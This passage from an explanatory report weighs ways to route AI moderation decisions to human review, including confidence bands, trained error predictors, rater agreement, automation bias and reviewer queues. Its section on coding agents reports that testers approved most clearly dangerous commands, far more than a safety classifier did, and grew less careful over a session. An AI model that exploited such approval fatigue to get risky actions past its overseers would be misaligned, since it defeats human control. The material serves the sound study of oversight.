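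The comparison would be fairer at equal review rates. An operator could reach a review rate of 35.5% using confidence alone by randomly choosing either the original band or the wider one for each post. This would allow about 1.3% of hateful posts and flag 6.9% of non-hateful posts, so disagreement would still do better on both. A well-chosen band between the two might narrow the gap.

Under the disagreement rule, an error goes undetected only if the filter makes it on both versions. The filter wrongly flagged 6.9% of non-hateful posts in English and repeated two-thirds of those flags on the mixed versions, so 4.6% of non-hateful posts remained wrongly flagged. It repeated few of its misses, because mixing the languages raised most scores. Disagreement therefore works well for finding errors that depend on the wording, including confident flips under paraphrase, but it can't find an error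 that the filter makes in every wording.

The test gave the disagreement rule an advantage it wouldn't have in a live service, because the second version of each mixed-language post was the English original, in effect a perfect translation. An operator with such a translation could filter the English instead. With the 0.965 cut-off, that would miss 4.1% of hateful posts and flag 3.1% of the others, with a review rate of 19.7%. The disagreement rule would prevent about 12 more errors per 1,000 posts but would require 158 more reviews, or 13 for each extra error prevented.

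A real translation would add mistakes, cost and delay, which the study did not measure. Both rules also send more posts to review when people mix languages, so those users would wait longer than people who write in English.

### Training a second model to predict errors

A filter's confidence is only one clue to whether its decision is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) combined several clues by training a second, simple linear model on past cases with known answers. This model predicts whether a moderator model's decision is correct, using the probabilities of the moderator's possible answers, the confidence level written in its output, and whether it answered that it couldn't decide. If the predicted probability that the decision is correct is too low, the case goes to a person.

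The researchers, most of whom work at the content-moderation company Zefr, tested this with nine moderator models on English texts and on short videos in 12 languages. They report that for GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, the predictor reduced total cost by 71% compared with the best raw confidence signal, but much of this reduction comes from an error in the cost formula.

Let $U$ be the number of errors that nobody catches, $K$ the number that review catches, and $W$ the number of correct decisions sent to review. An uncaught error costs $c_e$ and a review costs $c_r$. The published formula is

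$$C_{\text{published}} = c_e\,U + (c_r - c_e)\,K + c_r\,W$$

When a reviewer catches an error, $U$ falls by one, which already saves $c_e$. The second term then subtracts $c_e$ again. Each caught error is therefore credited twice. The plain total, assuming as the study does that reviewers are always right, is

$$C_{\text{plain}} = c_e\,U + c_r\,(K + W)$$

The test set for GPT-4o-mini had 150 errors in about 900 decisions. Leaving all the errors uncaught cost \$127, or about \$0.85 per error. A review cost 0.64 times as much as an error, or \$0.54. We can use these prices, along with the published costs and review counts, to calculate how many errors each method caught.

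| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Published cost | Plain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | \$127 | \$127 |
| Raw confidence | 339 | about 102 | \$138 | about \$224 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | about 100 | \$38 | about \$123 |

For raw confidence, 339 reviews cost \$184 and the 48 uncaught errors cost \$41. For the predictor, 148 reviews cost \$80 and the 50 uncaught errors cost \$42. The predictor saves only about \$4, or 3%, compared with no review, and would save nothing if it caught five or six fewer errors. Compared with the best raw signal, which would cost about \$219, it saves 44%, down from 71%.

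When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, review pays for itself only if at least 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. Of the decisions that the predictor sent to review, 68% were wrong, compared with 30% of those chosen by raw confidence. For the other six models on text, the predictor's plain cost was between about \$128 and \$164, so it saved nothing compared with no review. It also saved nothing for any of the nine models on video, where the plain cost was \$43 to \$64 with the predictor and \$42 without review.

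These results probably understate what the predictor could do, because the researchers chose its cut-offs with the same formula, which counts each caught error twice. This makes a review seem worthwhile when the chance of an error is only 32%, half the correct figure, and so leads to too many reviews. The paper's check of other review prices doesn't resolve this problem. If the decisions stay the same, cost should rise in a straight line with the review price, but the published costs for GPT-4o-mini go from 78 to 38 to 178.

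The predictor still found errors more efficiently than raw confidence. For GPT-4o-mini, it caught about as many errors with 56% fewer reviews. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the total cost would be about \$55 with the predictor, \$69 with raw confidence and \$127 without review. Errors that cause serious harm may well be that expensive relative to a review.

The predictor's benefit depends on how good the moderator's own confidence is. With the predictor, the chance that a correct decision ranks above a wrong one rose from 84% to 93% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 90.5% to 90.6% for GPT-4o. On video, it fell from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Bachar and colleagues also had the moderator reason step by step before answering, which made it more confident but no better calibrated.

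A trained predictor can also become outdated. In Doku's film-rating tests, a simple model trained to spot unusually large errors had a ROC-AUC of about 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new users, new films or later ratings. An operator would need to keep labelling recent cases, including some the predictor had not flagged as likely errors, to notice such a decline.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

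Bachar and colleagues let the moderator give two answers besides "yes" and "no". It should answer "inconclusive evidence" if it lacks a fact or can't make out an image, and "inconclusive definition" if the policy doesn't clearly cover the case. They suggest sending inconclusive-evidence cases to senior reviewers and using inconclusive-definition cases to improve the policy.

A single confidence value can't distinguish these problems. The phone request is hard because a fact is missing, while a post that quotes a slur to criticise it might be hard because the rule doesn't mention quotation. Reviewers would have to invent a rule to decide on the post, and they might invent different ones.

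Removing these labels from the predictor raised its cost, most visibly for two Gemini models, though the study calculated that cost with the faulty formula. The result suggests that the labels help to predict errors, but the study didn't check whether the moderator gave the right reason for its doubt. Answers with these labels were rare, at under 5% of the data. The labels can't help when a fact is missing but the moderator answers "yes" or "no" anyway.

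### Comments that divide people

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether low confidence picks out comments that people disagree about. It used a cheap commercial decision model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Disagreement was greatest when that share was half.

The model's confidence did not help find the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Its ROC-AUC for this task was 0.46, and guessing would give 0.5. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, although only 30% of raters thought it was. Rerunning the model wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its scores barely changed over five runs.

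Yadav got a better signal by asking narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. The model's average uncertainty over six of these questions had a ROC-AUC of 0.75. But on a smaller set of 435 comments, the figures were much closer, at 0.61 for the narrower questions and 0.56 for confidence. For Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, confidence was the better signal, perhaps because Perspective had been trained on these comments.

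Yadav found that the commercial model's ordinary confidence was better than the narrower questions for choosing cases to review when the aim was to reduce the damage from errors. People can disagree about a comment even when the better decision is clear. If half the raters call a comment toxic and a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false block, removing the comment is clearly the better choice. An operator who wants people to settle contested cases should therefore use a different signal from one who wants to prevent damaging errors.

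### Which errors each signal finds

In most of these tests, errors are more common among low-confidence decisions, but sending only those decisions to review often leaves about a third of the errors among the automatic decisions. Low confidence is a less reliable sign that a decision depends on wording. The other signals catch some of the cases it misses.

| Signal | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
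|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, or a score in the review band | Errors near the threshold, and some inputs in an unfamiliar language | Confident errors, and wordings that score far from others with the same meaning |
| Disagreement between two versions | Decisions that depend on wording, even confident ones | Errors that the filter repeats in both versions |
| A trained error predictor | Errors similar to those in its labelled examples | New kinds of error after the traffic or policy changes |
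| A stated lack of evidence or unclear policy | Cases that the model recognises it can't decide | Cases that it decides despite a missing fact or rule |
| Uncertainty over narrower questions | Comments that people disagree about, for some models | Costly errors on comments that the narrower questions don't single out |

None of these signals will identify an error that the filter makes with high confidence and in every wording, and that resembles nothing in the labelled examples. To find such errors, an operator has to label a random sample of the automatic decisions. This works well when errors are common. Jev was wrong on 5.7% of its confident decisions about Bluesky posts, so labelling 1,000 of them would reveal about 57 errors. In the first example of a filter with 90% recall, only about one in every 1,000 allowed requests was harmful, so labelling 1,000 of those would reveal about one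 missed harm. That is enough to show that such errors are rare, but not to remove them.

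## Do human reviewers decide these cases better?

Sending cases to human review reduces errors only if the reviewers are right more often than the filter on those cases. The most direct comparison comes from coding agents, where people approve or reject each action.

### Developers approving an agent's commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

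The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

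Testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This gap shows that the same people often push back when they have a whole plan to judge, but it isn't a clean measure of attention, since most commands are harmless and users can reject a plan because they dislike it.

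Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. The company doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study measured whether people noticed obvious problems, not how well they judged borderline cases.

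Testers in the study saw every prompt, so the result is stronger evidence against frequent prompts than against asking about a selected few. But fatigue during the session can't fully explain the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

Independent studies also suggest that repeated approval becomes a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. They also wrote fewer comments. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified because the agents' code had improved, but the study didn't measure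 code quality directly.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

Some approval prompts also give people too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

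### Asking people about fewer actions

If frequent prompts are the main problem, people should do better when a model picks out the actions that need their attention. Yan (2026) ran a small test of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

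One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group of 44 decided on only the ten actions a model had selected, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that selection helped.

The first group spent 142 seconds on its 18 prompts, and the second spent 120 seconds on its ten. If both groups spent the same time on the ten prompts they shared, the first group's other eight, which were routine, averaged less than three seconds each. People may already have been skimming the routine prompts and concentrating on the others.

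Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the test doesn't measure the effect of selection over a working day. Some of the seven actions were also things people might want, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which more than 80% of each group approved. Without that action, the groups blocked 68% and 60% of the remaining actions.

People in a third group wrote their own standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules but then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, so a rule that requires approval doesn't guarantee a careful decision.

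### How often moderators agree

A dangerous command has a right answer that doesn't depend on the reviewer. For a post near the threshold, the only answer key is usually what other people think. Studies measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers agree on every case and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

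*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) collected ten judgments on each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had censored. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinion. Written rules therefore improve agreement, but a lot of disagreement remains.

Annotators applying the rules called a post a violation in about 41% of their judgments, so two annotators would agree by chance 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.52 therefore means they disagreed on about 23% of posts. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least 11.5%. In the earlier example, an error rate of 10% removed more than half of the saving from review. These annotators weren't professional moderators, who might agree more often.

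Agreement can be much higher. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers judged whether posts on the social network Bluesky were safe and reached a kappa of 0.81. The figure was probably higher because their test set included a group of clearly safe posts and because they worked on the same project. They also found harm that Bluesky's moderation had missed. They judged 34.6% of posts unsafe in a "near-moderated" group that Bluesky had left unlabelled, compared with 2.7% of random posts.

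Volunteer moderators on Reddit often overrule one another or their automated tools. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions from 24 forums, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the decisions came from cases where two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. The forums averaged 1.15 decisions per comment, so most comments were judged only once and the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

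In 93% of disputed cases where a bot acted first and a person acted last, the person restored something the bot had just removed. Alipour and colleagues treat the last decision as correct, so this doesn't show that the people were right. The decisions also predate ChatGPT, and today's filters are better than the word lists that many of those forums used.

The same problem affects direct comparisons of accuracy. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that professional reviewers were more accurate than models from OpenAI, Google and Meta at classifying short videos for advertisers. But the answer key also came from professional reviewers, the researchers work for the moderation company Zefr, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

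Several reviewers can decide a difficult case together. If three people each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but each case takes three times as much reviewing work. Real reviewers share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. In *Venire*, Koshy (2024) used machine learning to choose cases for a panel of community moderators and found that this made decisions more consistent.

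### Showing reviewers the filter's verdict

A reviewer who sees the filter's verdict may simply repeat it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this tendency automation bias and describes it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

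In the earlier example of 5,000 reviewed requests, the filter alone would get 1,130 wrong, and reviewers with a 10% error rate would get 500 wrong. If the reviewers copied the filter's verdict on a random half of the requests and judged the rest themselves, they would get 815 wrong. The operator would pay for all 5,000 reviews but get only half the reduction in errors.

People can also trust a system too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants rejected advice they knew to be 85% accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found both kinds of error among people checking AI-generated labels. Participants who liked AI left more wrong labels in place, while sceptics changed more correct ones but were more accurate overall.

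AI help works better when reviewers can check it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cited its evidence for people reviewing court cases. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and they worked 26% faster. But the case file often shows whether a legal requirement was met, and a borderline post may have nothing comparable to cite.

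None of these experiments gave trained moderators a risk score for borderline posts, so the size of the effect in moderation is uncertain. An operator could measure it by hiding the score on a random share of cases and comparing the decisions.

### When the queue outgrows the team

*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) reports that moderators make hundreds to thousands of decisions per shift under targets for both speed and accuracy. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), the fastest professional moderator averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45 seconds.

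Working quickly may cause more mistakes. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) asked people to judge whether content was true. They were right 67.3% of the time when they answered within 34 seconds and 74.1% when they took longer. The participants weren't trained moderators, and they chose their own pace, so this doesn't prove that hurrying caused the errors.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month for Facebook in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

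Suppose a smaller platform receives 50,000 posts an hour and sends 1% of them, or 500, to ten reviewers, who can handle 600 an hour at a minute per post. If the review rate doubles, perhaps because of a news event or a change in how users write, the reviewers will receive 1,000 posts an hour. In the study by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues, posts that mixed Tamil and English needed review about twice as often as the English versions.

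The team now receives 1,000 posts an hour, 400 more than it can review. After eight hours, 3,200 posts are waiting, and a new arrival waits more than five hours. Even if the review rate then returns to 1%, the team can spare only 100 reviews an hour for the backlog, so clearing it takes another 32 hours of work.

Reviewers could keep up by spending 36 seconds on each post. Suppose they get 10% of posts wrong when they spend a minute on each. If hurrying raises their error rate by about a quarter, as the gap in *Interrupting the Chain* would suggest, they will get 13% wrong. The table shows wrong outcomes after eight hours and 8,000 posts, assuming that a fifth of the posts are harmful and that posts stay up until someone reviews them.

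| What the team does | Reviewers' mistakes | Harmful posts up without review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a minute per post and lets the queue grow | 480 | 640 | 1,120 |
| Takes 36 seconds, with 13% errors | 1,040 | 0 | 1,040 |
| Takes 36 seconds, with 20% errors | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Takes a minute, but reviews only the 4,800 riskiest posts | 480 | 256 | 736 |

At an error rate of 20%, hurried review produces as many wrong outcomes as leaving all 8,000 posts up, but most of the mistakes are wrongful removals rather than missed harm. The last row assumes that the filter allows the other 3,200 posts and that 8% of them are harmful. This option gives the best result because the team spends its time where a review is most likely to change the outcome.

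Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that makes this adjustment automatically. It sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the filter outweighs the delay that reviewing it would add for other posts, estimated from the number already waiting. As the queue grows, the range of posts that get a review shrinks. A platform could therefore review a post when the queue is short and leave an identical one to the filter when it is long. Their analysis assumes that reviewers always find the right answer.

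Over a longer period, an operator can hire more people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated different levels of staffing using tweets from one day in September 2022. A model ranked the tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, and people reviewed them from the top. With the number of moderators the company had reported, review prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue.

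In this simulation, people reviewed the highest-ranked tweets instead of a middle range. No automatic threshold worked well, because even among the tweets with the highest hate scores, many were offensive but not hateful. If a filter's blocks are unreliable at every score, reviewing only a middle range and automatically blocking everything above it will leave many wrongful blocks unreviewed.

### What EU law requires

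The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to an online platform about decisions such as the removal of a post. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article doesn't require a person to check the original removal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and the Act mentions the need to stay aware of automation bias. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety rules. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so Article 14 won't normally apply to a platform's or chatbot's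 safety filter.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

A reviewer who is no more accurate than the filter can still be useful. When a platform removes someone's post, that person may want an explanation from somebody with the authority to reverse the decision. An automated system can produce an explanation too, but it can't take responsibility for the rule or decide that the rule should change.

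An appeal can also add facts the filter didn't have, such as proof that the person who asked about a phone's PIN owns the phone.

Human review doesn't provide these benefits automatically. In the Reddit data, only about 16% of comments had an interpretable reason recorded for any decision. A person who approves nearly every prompt takes on responsibility for the outcome with little control over it. To be accountable in practice, reviewers need enough time, the relevant facts and the power to overrule the filter.

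Reviews also produce the labels that developers use to improve a filter. Lykouris and Weng point out that a filter learns only from the posts it sends to reviewers, so it can stay wrong about the kinds of post it never sends. If reviewers copy the filter's verdicts, training on their labels will also reinforce its mistakes.

Most of these benefits don't require a person to see every borderline case before the filter acts. Appeals can provide reasons and corrections after a wrongful block, and reviewers can label a random sample of automatic decisions without seeing the score. But a later correction comes too late if the action can't be undone.
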